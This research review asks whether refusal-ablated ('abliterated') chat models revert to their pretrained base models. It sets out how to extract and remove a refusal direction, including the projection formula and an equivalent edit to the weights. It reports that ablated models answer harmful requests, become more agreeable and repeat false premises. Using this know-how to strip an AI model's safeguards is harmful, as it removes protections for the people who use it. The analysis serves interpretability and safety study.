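# Refusal-ablated chat models compared with their pretrained base models

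## Base models, chat models and refusal ablation

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers build a chat model in two phases. In pretraining, they train the network to predict text from a very large corpus of web pages, books and code, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train the base model further to follow instructions, hold a dialogue and refuse some requests.

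Refusal ablation edits a chat model by removing one direction from its internal activations. The edited model then answers most of the harmful requests that it used to decline. Practitioners call the edit "abliteration" when they build it permanently into the model's weights, and many such models are publicly available. Developers train refusal during post-training, so removing it might restore the base model. It might instead leave the chat model otherwise unchanged, or produce a model that resembles neither.

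### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues text. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user prompts one by supplying a sequence of tokens for it to continue. On the web, questions often appear in lists, so "What is the boiling point of water?" may well be followed by "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" For this reason, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, expect a base model to follow a question with another question more often than with an answer.

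The text around a request changes how a base model is likely to continue it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model already works as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt looks like a transcript between a user and an "Assistant". In 2021, Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The model was still only predicting text, but the samples made a helpful reply the most probable text. Marks and colleagues compare a base model to an author who can write many characters. They suggest that post-training refines one of those characters, the Assistant, and leaves the author in place, though they are unsure how complete an explanation this is.

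Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then raises the probability of answers that judges prefer relative to answers they reject. Next, reinforcement learning rewards the model's own sampled answers according to a score. All of these stages use a chat template, a fixed layout of special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The chat model also learns to emit a token that ends its turn.

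A base model has no chat template and doesn't reliably stop at the end of a reply. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), which compared base and chat models on tool use, therefore had to set its own rule for when a base model's reply was over. Using a chat template can also make a base model's output unusable. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish, so the experiments had to use plain text instead.

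Some recent base models handle chat templates better. *Sharpening Tax* tested eight base models on a tool-calling benchmark using their chat counterparts' templates. Six scored zero, but the two Qwen3.5 base models already wrote well-formed tool calls, probably because their pretraining text included that format. The term "base model" therefore refers to a stage of training and does not guarantee that the model was trained without chat-formatted text.

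If a refusal-ablated chat model and its base model get identical prompts, one of them reads an unfamiliar format, but if the prompts differ, some of the difference in behaviour comes from the prompts. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) measured how large that share can be by asking eight pairs of base and chat models questions that invite self-reference and counting disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". Base models gave disclaimers in 12% of answers to plain text. Chat models gave them in 36% of answers to plain text and 53% with the chat template. Of the 41-point gap between base models in plain text and chat models in their template, 24 points remain when both get plain text, and the template accounts for the other 17. A comparison of ablated and base models that ignores the template's effect will attribute the whole gap to the models.

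### Finding and removing a refusal direction

At every layer the network represents each token as an activation, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in most current models. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations within each set, and subtracted:

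d = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Each layer and token position yields its own candidate for d. The authors kept the candidate that controlled refusal most effectively while disturbing other behaviour little, and scaled it to length one to get the refusal direction, r. The name describes the direction's effect on the model's output. The authors left open what the direction represents inside the model, which could be refusal, "harm" or "danger".

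Ablation sets the component of an activation x along r to zero:

x' = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts that much of r from x. Suppose that each activation had only two numbers, and that harmful requests averaged (5, 5) and harmless ones (2, 1). The difference d is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r is (0.6, 0.8). For the harmful average, r·x is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and x' is (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). For the harmless average, r·x is 2, and x' is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The two averages are now identical, so any later computation gives the same result for both. An activation at right angles to r, such as (−4, 3), is unchanged because its dot product with r is zero.

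The loss is proportionally much smaller with thousands of dimensions. Requests differ in many ways, and the edit erases only one of them. But it does so at every layer and for every token, so no later layer can write the missing component back.

Steering by addition adds the full difference d, giving x' = x + d. In the example, this moves the harmless average from (2, 1) to (5, 5), where the harmful requests lie. Subtracting d moves the harmful average to the harmless one, but this is not equivalent to ablation. Subtraction also moves the harmless average to (−1, −3), where neither kind of request normally falls, and Arditi and colleagues found that it disturbed the models' handling of harmless text more than ablation did.

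*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* tested these interventions on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, drawn from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The main test used 100 harmful requests. A search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" identified refusals, and a classifier judged whether each reply was safe. Both measures were needed because a reply can avoid every stock phrase and still contain nothing harmful. The unmodified chat models refused nearly all the requests, and ablating one direction suppressed refusal across the models. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, the share of replies with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share judged safe from 97% to 15%.

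Adding the refusal direction had the opposite effect. When given 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse and gave reasons. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The ablated Llama 3 model still repeated a standard refusal sentence when asked to, so the edit does more than block certain words. In some models, the effect of ablation depended heavily on the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). On a different set of harmful requests, the ablated Llama 2 7B model gave harmful answers to 79.9% without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its developer's default one, which contains explicit safety instructions. Such instructions had little effect on ablated Qwen models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that more refusal survives in some newer open models than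 in their predecessors, though not in all, and describes the evidence for a single refusal direction as mixed.

### Three hypotheses about the ablated model

The reversion hypothesis holds that refusal helps keep a chat model in its role, so removing it makes the model behave more like its base model. This is plausible. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues (2025), who found an "Assistant Axis" in activation space. Pushing a chat model away from the Assistant end of that axis appears to make it lose its identity as an AI assistant. A single direction can therefore matter a great deal to the role, but the reversion hypothesis requires the refusal direction to matter in a similar way.

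According to the same-assistant hypothesis, post-training gave the chat model many habits, and ablation removes only refusal. Arditi and colleagues take roughly this view when they describe their edit as surgical.

Under the altered-assistant hypothesis, the ablated model is still an assistant, but ablation has changed other dispositions along with refusal. The ablated direction might also represent something like caution or a sense of danger, which the model uses even when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Or the model's own compliant text might affect its later behavior. Marks and colleagues point out that once a reply opens compliantly, the model infers that the Assistant is complying and continues accordingly. Because the model was trained on human writing, it may also give a character who agrees to everything other traits that differ from the original assistant's.

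The hypotheses make different predictions about five things that an experimenter can observe.

| | Reversion to the base model | Same assistant without refusals | Altered assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue format | Mishandles the template, adds further questions or turns, fails to stop | Answers in its turn and stops | Answers in its turn and stops |
| Harmful requests | Any plausible continuation: a list, a story, at times a refusal | The chat model's usual kind of answer, now given to requests it declined | Answers, but with a change in tone, caution or judgement |
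| Prediction of ordinary text | Moves towards the base model's | Stays at the chat model's | Stays near the chat model's, with departures on some subjects |
| Self-description | AI disclaimers drop to the base model's rate | Unchanged | Shifts in ways the base model does not explain |
| Internal circuits | Circuits that post-training created stop working | They work as before | They work, some more strongly or weakly |

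The easiest way to test whether a refusal-ablated chat model has reverted to its base model is to check how it handles dialogue. If it still follows the chat template, answers the question and ends its turn, it has kept behaviors learned in post-training. The test is weaker for recent base models that were pretrained on chat-like text, since they may also pass it.

Most evaluations use harmful requests, but these are poor at distinguishing the three hypotheses, which all predict fewer refusals than the chat model gives. Some base models also refuse a share of harmful requests when the prompt casts them as an assistant, so the refusal rate alone cannot identify which kind of model an experimenter has. The form of the answer is more informative, because an assistant tends to give a direct, well-organised reply, while a base model tends to drift into unrelated text.

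Researchers measure text prediction by loss, which is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. Post-training shifts a model's predictions away from ordinary web text and towards the assistant's replies. If reversion is correct, an ablated model should recover some of the base model's skill on web text and lose some of the chat model's skill on assistant replies. If both losses stay close to the chat model's, that is evidence against reversion. It doesn't rule out an altered assistant, because an average over many documents can hide a large change on a few subjects.

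Self-description needs more careful interpretation than the other observations. Under the reversion hypothesis, Maczan's figures imply that disclaimers should fall towards 12% if the format stays constant. But Arditi and colleagues counted refusals using a list of phrases that includes "As an AI" and "As a language model". Disclaiming an inner life and declining a request share vocabulary and perhaps some internal mechanisms, so an edit aimed at one could weaken the other, and disclaimers would then drop for reasons unrelated to the base model.

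The strongest evidence on whether refusal ablation returns a chat model to its base state would come from a circuit (a set of connected components that together perform one function) that post-training built and the base model lacks. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes one candidate, a mechanism that lets a chat model notice when experimenters have inserted a foreign vector into its activations. The experimenters did not find the circuit in base models, and it survived refusal ablation. That result counts against full reversion in the models they studied. It does not show whether the edit changed the assistant, which depends on whether the circuit still behaves the same way.

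An ablated model may fall under different headings in different rows, and the pattern may vary between models. Full reversion is the strongest claim and the easiest to refute. The same-assistant hypothesis is hard to establish because it holds that nothing except refusal changed, so any new test could refute it.

### Two kinds of assistant without scruples

People sometimes describe an ablated model as an assistant without scruples. This can mean either that the model still represents a request as harmful but this representation no longer leads it to refuse, or that the model no longer represents the harm at all.

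The difference would show in ordinary use. If a user asked how to combine two cleaning products, unaware that they give off a toxic gas together, an assistant that recognises harm but never declines could answer and add a warning. An assistant that no longer recognises harm would have no basis for a warning. The first assistant could also sort requests into dangerous and safe ones when asked, or go back to declining if an operator told it to.

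The extraction method does not establish which condition ablation produces. The refusal direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. In a chat model, these requests differ both in content and in the response the model is about to give, so the direction combines both differences.

In one exchange, Arditi and colleagues gave the ablated Llama 3 8B model five requests and asked which it should reject. It picked the same three as the unmodified model, so something in it still separated those requests from the others. But its reasons made little sense. For example, it rejected a request for weapon instructions because the question was factual rather than creative. The model may have recognised the harm but lost the link to an explanation, or it may have repeated a learned account of itself that no longer matched its behaviour. One exchange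 is not enough to tell which of these happened.

### Helpful-only models and a trap in the terminology

Some developers train helpful-only models, which learn to follow instructions without learning to refuse harmful ones. These models are a natural standard of comparison for refusal-ablated models. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used unreleased variants of Anthropic's Claude models that share a pretrained base model with the public versions but had post-training designed to avoid refusals. Comparing variants that share a base model helps to separate differences in capability from differences in the demeanour that post-training gives to the model's character. If ablation removes refusals and otherwise leaves the assistant unchanged, an ablated model should resemble its helpful-only counterpart more than it resembles their common base model.

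Helpful-only models are an imperfect standard. Lindsey notes that they came from a different post-training process, which put less emphasis on both honesty and harmlessness, so they differ from the public models in more than refusal. They can also still refuse some requests. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines the helpful-only version as one without any safeguards, but reports that it occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks. Developers rarely publish these models, so outside researchers usually have only the base model and the chat model to compare with an ablated one.

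Many papers on ablation call the unmodified chat model the "base" model because the edit starts from it. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026), for instance, "KL divergence from the base model" apparently refers to divergence from the unmodified chat model. (KL divergence measures how far one model's next-token probabilities differ from another's.) Arditi and colleagues reserve "base" for pretrained models and call the unedited chat model the "baseline", but they also shorten "Qwen 1.8B Chat" to "Qwen 1.8B", which looks like the name of a pretrained model. A reader who takes "base" to mean the pretrained model can mistake a small divergence for strong evidence that the ablated model has reverted to the pretrained model, when it has actually stayed close to the chat model.

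## What removing one direction can and cannot undo

Post-training changes almost every weight in the model, while refusal ablation removes only one direction, so there is reason to doubt, even before any experiment, that ablation restores the base model. However, this argument is about weights, and a model's behaviour does not follow from its weights in any simple way.

### What ablation does to the weights

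Every layer of the model reads from the residual stream, a running total of activations, and adds its output to it. Let W be a base-model matrix that writes to this stream. Post-training adds a change D, so the chat model's matrix is W + D.

Ablation can act on the activations while the model runs, but Arditi and colleagues show that an edit to the weights has exactly the same effect. Let P be the projection onto the refusal direction, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies along it, and let I be the operation that leaves a vector unchanged. Ablation turns the chat matrix into (I − P)(W + D). Subtracting the base matrix gives the gap between the ablated model and the base model:

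(I − P)(W + D) − W = (I − P)D − PW

The term (I − P)D is everything post-training changed outside the refusal direction, and ablation leaves all of it in place. The term PW is what the base model already wrote along the refusal direction, and ablation deletes it. The two terms are at right angles and cannot cancel, so the gap is zero only if post-training changed nothing outside the refusal direction and the base model wrote nothing along it. Some base models also refuse harmful requests, so they probably do write along it.

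Suppose a matrix outputs two numbers for some input, and the refusal direction is the first axis. The base model outputs (1, 2) and post-training adds (2, 5), so the chat model outputs (3, 7). Ablation leaves (0, 7), which matches neither model. This differs from the base output by (−1, 5), because ablation removed the 1 that the base model had on the first axis and kept the 5 that post-training added on the second. Ablation would restore the base output if that output were (0, 2) and post-training added (2, 0). The chat model would then output (2, 2), and removing the first axis would leave (0, 2).

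Many matrices only read from the residual stream, such as those that determine which earlier tokens a layer attends to. The edit does not change them, so they keep all of D. After ablation, their input has no component along the refusal direction, but they still process every other direction with the weights post-training gave them.

### How much post-training changes

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared eight pairs of base and chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Post-training had altered nearly every tensor (a named array of weights, such as one matrix). Only 2 of 339 tensors stayed identical in Qwen2.5-7B, and none of 291 did in Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were mostly small. Their average size relative to the base weights was 0.6% in Mistral 7B, 4.5% in Llama 3.1 8B and 15.6% in Llama 3.2 1B.

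Fine-tuning can change a model's weights in many directions even when the change is small. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) measured the change in 13 released pairs, most of them a base model and its chat version. Between 91% and 99% of the available directions were at least a hundredth as strong as the strongest, nearly as many as in random noise. But unlike in noise, a few directions were much stronger than the rest. When Altaf instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strongest direction accounted for an average of 4.2% of a matrix's change, measured by squared size, compared with 0.6% for a random matrix.

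That figure limits how far ablation could move such a model back toward its base model. Even if the refusal direction were the strongest direction in every matrix and the base model never wrote to it, removing it would leave 95.8% of the squared distance to the base weights, or about 98% of the distance itself.

If the base model does write to the refusal direction, ablation can move the weights further from the base model's. It brings a matrix closer to W only if D has a larger component along that direction than W does. This condition is hard to meet when D is a few per cent of the size of W. Wang reports a change of 4.5% for the released Qwen2.5-0.5B pair. If the base matrix writes to the refusal direction about as much as to any other of its 896 dimensions, over half of the squared change would have to lie along that direction. Llama 3.2 1B changed more and has 2,048 dimensions, so about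 2% of the squared change would be enough, and ablation might bring its weights slightly closer to the base model's.

The strong directions also carry much besides refusal. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) traced some of them, in chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, to solving mathematical problems, using emoji and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for a part of the weight change that served only safety and found none. Updates from harmful and useful fine-tuning overlapped heavily. This is compatible with the success of refusal ablation, since one direction in the activations can control refusal even if the weights that produce it also have other functions.

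### Small edits with large effects

None of these measurements shows that an ablated model behaves like a chat model, because a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a handful of weights in OLMo-1B to zero, which raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) 3,663-fold. Removing the largest weights from five other models had no measurable effect, so such weights are not easy to find in every model.

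Two changes of equal size can also have opposite effects. Altaf added random noise to each weight matrix of the base model Qwen3-0.6B, equal in size to the change post-training had made to that matrix. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. The real change produced a chat model that scored 64.5%.

Conversely, two models can have very different weights and behave the same way. Wang shuffled the order of the neurons inside one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together. The block still computed the same function, up to rounding error, but the cosine similarity between its weights and the chat model's fell from about 1 to 0.002.

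An ablated model could behave like its base model without having the base model's weights. For example, post-training might teach a model many assistant habits that later layers apply only when the activation's component along the refusal direction exceeds 1. Ablation sets that component to zero, so all the habits would stop, even though the weights behind them would still be there.

Ablating the refusal direction could turn off assistant behavior even on harmless requests, because the component along that direction need not be zero there. In the example that introduced ablation, the component averaged 2 on harmless requests and 7 on harmful ones. The algebra allows a switch that turns on assistant behavior when the component exceeds 1. Such a switch would normally be on for both kinds of request, and ablation would turn it off for both.

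### Safety training as a thin layer

The case for reversion is stronger if post-training adds only a thin layer over an intact base model. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, a general form of this idea. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which format to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists three kinds of support: researchers have adapted base models to complex tasks with a few training examples, with changes to a few parameters, or with a good prompt alone.

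*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) adds an experiment in which a small chat model supplied a single word whenever a 70-billion-parameter base model's next-word prediction was uncertain. A few stylistic words such as "Sure" were enough to narrow the base model's output to the range typical of chat models. If a few words can make a base model behave something like an assistant, perhaps a small edit can make a chat model behave like a base model again. Critics of the hypothesis reply that reasoning keeps improving with more post-training data, which is hard to explain if post-training only selects a format.

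Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) give a concrete mechanism for the thin-layer view in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied GPT-2 medium, a small base model, and located vectors in its weights that make toxic words more likely. They then trained the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training. Its average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

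DPO hardly changed the toxic vectors. Small adjustments spread over many earlier weights shifted the activations so that they triggered these vectors less often. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the toxic behaviour rather than removing it. To check this, they made seven of the toxic vectors easier to trigger, and toxicity returned to 0.458.

The edit restored the base model's toxicity, but the edited model still predicted ordinary text like the tuned model, which suggests that it had not simply reverted. The original GPT-2 had a perplexity of 21.7 on Wikipedia text, DPO raised it to 23.34, and the edit left it almost unchanged at 23.30. The experiment shows that one suppressed behaviour can return without the rest of the base model's behaviour. It is only an analogy for refusal ablation, though, because it involved one small model that had never learned to hold a dialogue or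 refuse.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation on GPT-2 and three larger models. They set the toxic neurons in each untuned model to their post-DPO activation levels. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the same type of layer, some of which raised toxicity while others lowered it. The pretrained vectors again stayed almost the same, which supports the claim that training leaves the base model's mechanisms in place. But the result counts against the idea that training simply turns off a few harmful components.

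Yang and colleagues also found that subtracting a single toxicity direction from the untuned models' activations achieved between half and nine-tenths of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Changing one direction can therefore reproduce much of the effect that a widely distributed change has on one behaviour, which may be why refusal ablation works.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the most direct argument for reversion in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They hold that tuned models are "elastic" and tend to spring back towards their pretraining distribution. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on up to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster, and the decline then levelled off. Ji and colleagues take the levelling off as a sign that the models were nearly back at the pretraining distribution. *Continual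 Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on their theory, argues that models tend to revert because pretraining data vastly outnumber alignment data.

This evidence is hard to apply to ablation. Ji and colleagues scored the safety of answers in this test, so a model that had learned to give unsafe answers would produce much the same curve as one returning to its base state. Their theory also covers training on new data. Ablation involves no further training, so the theory does not predict that an ablated model will return to its base state.

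Even if safety training adds only a thin layer, the model beneath it might not be the base model. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained small models on an artificial language in which certain combinations of task and object counted as unsafe. They taught the models to follow instructions before adding safety training, so they could isolate the weight change that safety training made. That change acted strongly on unsafe inputs and hardly at all on safe ones, and the change's output lay mostly in directions that the instruction-tuned weight matrix barely used.

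These findings resemble the conditions under which removing a direction restores an earlier matrix, but here the earlier matrix belongs to a model that already follows instructions. If D is the sum of an instruction-tuning change and a separate safety change, removing only the safety change leaves W plus the instruction-tuning change, which would give an assistant that was never trained to refuse. A thin safety layer of this kind favours the same-assistant hypothesis over reversion.

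It is unclear how far this carries over to real chat models. Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama models, but they compared base models with finished chat models, which does not separate safety training from instruction tuning. And the matrices they analysed affect the residual stream only indirectly, by feeding into the matrices that write to it.

As a matter of algebra, ablating one direction cannot restore the base weights when post-training has changed many directions, as it had in all the pairs Altaf measured. Only experiments can show whether the model's behaviour reverts, because a tiny part of the weight change could control the assistant's habits.

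## Ablated models compared with the chat models they came from

Most experiments on refusal ablation compare the ablated model only with the chat model it came from. This comparison shows how much ablation changed the model, but not whether it made the model more like the base model.

### Benchmarks and harmless requests

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested their 13 chat models on six standard benchmarks before and after ablation. Five of the six test knowledge and reasoning, including GSM8K and the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which covers dozens of subjects. Accuracy on these five fell by less than one percentage point on average. Llama 3 70B, for example, went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K. The largest drop was on GSM8K, where Qwen 7B went from 48.1% to 41.8%.

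Ablation therefore does little general damage, but this is weak evidence against reversion because a base model can do well on the same questions. In the Qwen3-0.6B pair that Altaf tested, the base and chat models were only five points apart on GSM8K. Arditi and colleagues also presented the questions as plain text without a chat template, which is the format that suits a base model best.

Arditi and colleagues gave a random sample of harmless requests to Llama 3 8B and its ablated version. Both models always chose the most probable next token, so any difference between the replies had to come from the edit. Many replies matched word for word. When asked for five foods native to Mexico, both models began with the same foods in the same order and described them identically. When asked to summarise a successful small business in one sentence, both introduced the summary in the same words and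 picked the eyewear company Warby Parker. These replies differed only in later details, such as whether the summary ended with the number of customers or the company's valuation.

A model that had gone back to continuing text would probably not match the chat model's phrasing this closely. But the similarity is partly due to how Arditi and colleagues selected directions, since they chose ones whose removal had little effect on other behaviour. An ablated model whose maker skipped that check may differ more from its chat model.

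Ablation can also leave moral judgement largely intact. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the refusal direction from the chat version of OLMo-3 7B. The refusal rate fell from 0.25 to zero, while the model's score on judging conduct right or wrong hardly changed (0.73 versus 0.75). A simple classifier could still detect moral content in the model's activations with 100% accuracy. This fits the view that models represent harm and refusal separately. However, the unmodified model refused only a quarter of the test requests, so ablation had less refusal to remove than in most of the models Arditi and colleagues studied.

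### Prediction of ordinary text

Text prediction distinguishes base models from chat models better than benchmarks do, because post-training makes some models much worse at predicting text. Arditi and colleagues measured loss on The Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, again without a chat template. A 0.1 rise in loss means the model typically gave the actual next token about 10% less probability.

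Gemma 7B gives the strongest evidence that ablation does not turn a chat model back into a base model. Its chat version had a loss of 5.975, compared with 3.506 for Gemma 2B and between 1.86 and 2.92 for the other eleven models. Arditi and colleagues noticed that Gemma 7B predicts unfamiliar kinds of text unusually badly. Ablation lowered its loss only to 5.963, and the loss should have dropped much further if the model had become a base model again.

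Arditi and colleagues did not measure the base models' loss, but Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did so for a smaller Gemma, Gemma 2B, in a study of sparse autoencoders, *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. On The Pile, the base model's loss was 2.11 and the chat model's was 3.13, a gap of about one. In Arditi and colleagues' test, ablation lowered the Gemma 2B chat model's loss from 3.506 to 3.489, a drop of 0.017, which is less than 2% of that gap.

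The two groups' figures for the same chat model differ by almost 0.4 because they used different samples of The Pile. That difference is too small to change the conclusion. The base version of Gemma 7B probably predicts text at least as well as the smaller base Gemma. If so, fully reverting to the base model would have cut the 7B chat model's loss by more than three.

Kissane and colleagues report that the weights of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2B are unusually far apart. In the other two pairs they tested, the chat model's loss was higher than the base model's by 0.19 for Mistral 7B and 0.70 for Qwen1.5 0.5B. Both gaps are much larger than the effect of ablation. Across Arditi and colleagues' 13 models, ablation changed the loss on The Pile by at most 0.027, lowering it in six models and raising it in seven.

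If ablation moved a chat model back toward its base model, the ablated model should also get worse at predicting an assistant's replies. To check this, Arditi and colleagues had each chat model answer 100 harmless requests and then measured the ablated model's loss on those answers. The loss rose in all 13 models, by 0.003 to 0.068. Some rise was almost inevitable, because each answer consisted of the chat model's own most probable tokens and nearly any edit would make them less probable. Subtracting the refusal direction instead of ablating it raised the loss by 0.10 to 0.60. The ablated models thus stayed close to their chat models on both web text and assistant replies, and the web text results showed no consistent move toward the base model.

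### How ablated models describe themselves

Ablation can stop a model from refusing requests without changing which ones it says it should refuse. When Arditi and colleagues asked the ablated Llama 3 8B model which of five requests it should reject, it chose the same ones as the unmodified model but gave different reasons. The unmodified model cited the law, danger and its own values, while the ablated model called the queries delightful and said it should reject a request for a violent manifesto because it was "not equipped to generate opinion-based content".

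Post-training teaches a chat model both to refuse requests and to talk about what it refuses, and here ablation removed only the refusals. The ablated model still answered as an assistant with rules about what it should do, which is evidence against it having reverted to the base model's behavior. But no one asked the base version of Llama 3 8B the same question.

An ablated model can also use the wording of a refusal while complying with the request. One reply from the ablated Qwen 72B model began by stating that an AI language model could not help with illegal activities, and then helped. A count of refusal phrases records this reply as a refusal, but a safety classifier records it as harmful. AI disclaimers may therefore be weak evidence of whether an ablated model will comply.

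Ablation also often leaves some refusals in place. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a direction derived from safety refusals and still measured refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that models decline for other reasons, such as incomplete or unanswerable ones.

### The drop on TruthfulQA

Scores did change on TruthfulQA, the sixth benchmark in Arditi and colleagues' tests. It consists of questions that many people answer wrongly, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. In the multiple-choice version, a model scores well if it assigns more probability to true answers than to false ones.

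Scores fell in all 13 models, by an average of 3.2 points. The smallest drop was in Llama 2 70B, from 52.8% to 51.8%, and the largest in Yi 6B, from 50.1% to 44.2%. Within each of the five families, larger models lost less. Qwen 1.8B lost 4.6 points, for example, and Qwen 72B lost 1.4.

A newer and fairly large model shows a bigger drop. In an informal 2026 test, a widely downloaded ablated version of Qwen3.5-27B scored 51.4% on TruthfulQA, against 58.3% for the unmodified chat model. Under stricter scoring, which counts only whether the model's top choice is true, the score fell from 40.3% to 34.5%. The MMLU score barely changed, from 84.4% to 83.8%. The maker of this version describes the edit as crude, so some of the larger drop may come from how it was done.

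Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA comes close to the subjects that chat models refuse to discuss, since it includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. In one of their examples, the question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unmodified Llama 3 8B model generated an answer that disputed the premise on the grounds that no conclusive evidence supported it. The ablated model's answer acknowledged the lack of definitive proof, but then gave reasons governments might hide the truth, such as national security and fear of panic.

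In that reply the model still had the relevant fact but had become readier to go along with the question. This suggests a second explanation, that ablation makes a model more agreeable in general. The two explanations overlap, but they predict different results on neutral subjects such as chemistry or grammar. Answers there should stay the same if the problem is only that some questions resemble requests a chat model would refuse, whereas a model that has become more agreeable should accept false premises there too.

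The change is uneven. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the ablated Llama 3 70B model corrected the user and listed evidence that the Earth is round.

Informal experiments in 2026 gave evidence against a third possibility, that ablation damages the model's knowledge of what is true. In a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, a classifier that read the activations told true statements from false ones about as well after ablation (86.7%) as before (87.3%). But the ablated model ranked the true answer above a false one less often, in 46.3% of pairs instead of 49.9%.

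The effect was larger when the models wrote their own answers. The share of answers with at least one false claim rose from 18.6% to 30.6% for Qwen and from 42.2% to 47.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while a Gemma model showed no increase. These results suggest that ablation changes the claims some models make more than it changes the information stored in them. The evidence comes from one edit per model and from AI judges whose ratings agreed only moderately well with those of human graders.

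Partial reversion could also lower TruthfulQA scores. Base models learn from human writing, which often repeats popular misconceptions, so a chat model that moved toward its base model might repeat them more often. None of these tests included the base model, so they cannot distinguish this explanation from greater agreeableness. The loss measurements make a general return to the base model unlikely but would not reveal a small shift on a narrow set of questions.

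### Stock-market decisions

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for side effects in a task unrelated to refusal. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a transcript of a debate about a stock. It then predicted whether the stock would rise or fall, stated its confidence from 0 to 1, and wrote a one-sentence "confession" against its own decision.

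The task covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, from March to July 2026. Fafuła tested two chat models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, and an ablated version of each. The paper calls the unmodified chat models "base", but the study included no pretrained base model. Each of the four models made five calls for every company and week, or 5,400 per model and 21,600 in total.

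Fafuła chose the task because short-term movements in a single stock are close to random, and none of the models showed any skill at predicting them. If no model can do well by having better information, a stable difference between two models given the same material reflects their tendencies.

The unmodified chat models made all 10,800 of their calls without a single refusal, so ablation had no refusals to remove. The ablated models still behaved differently:

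| Effect of ablation | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls that a stock would rise | up 12.2 points | up 7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | down 0.008 | up 0.109 |
| Length of the confession | up 4.0 words | up 7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of confession | from 3.68 to 2.73 | from 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Concessive words, such as "although", per 100 words | from 0.79 to 2.18 | from 1.29 to 2.28 |
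| Share of calls with a one-week horizon | almost unchanged, near 100% | from about 95% to about 55% |

The rise in optimism is the firmest result, because Fafuła had registered the prediction before collecting the data. The 95% confidence interval is 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. The Warsaw market's rise over the period cannot explain the gap, because each ablated model received the same briefs as the chat model it came from. The ablated models were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

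The findings about wording are more tentative. Fafuła had planned to fix the list of uncertainty words in advance but settled it only after the run. A registered prediction that ablation would make very low confidence rarer also failed, because almost no calls from any model had confidence that low.

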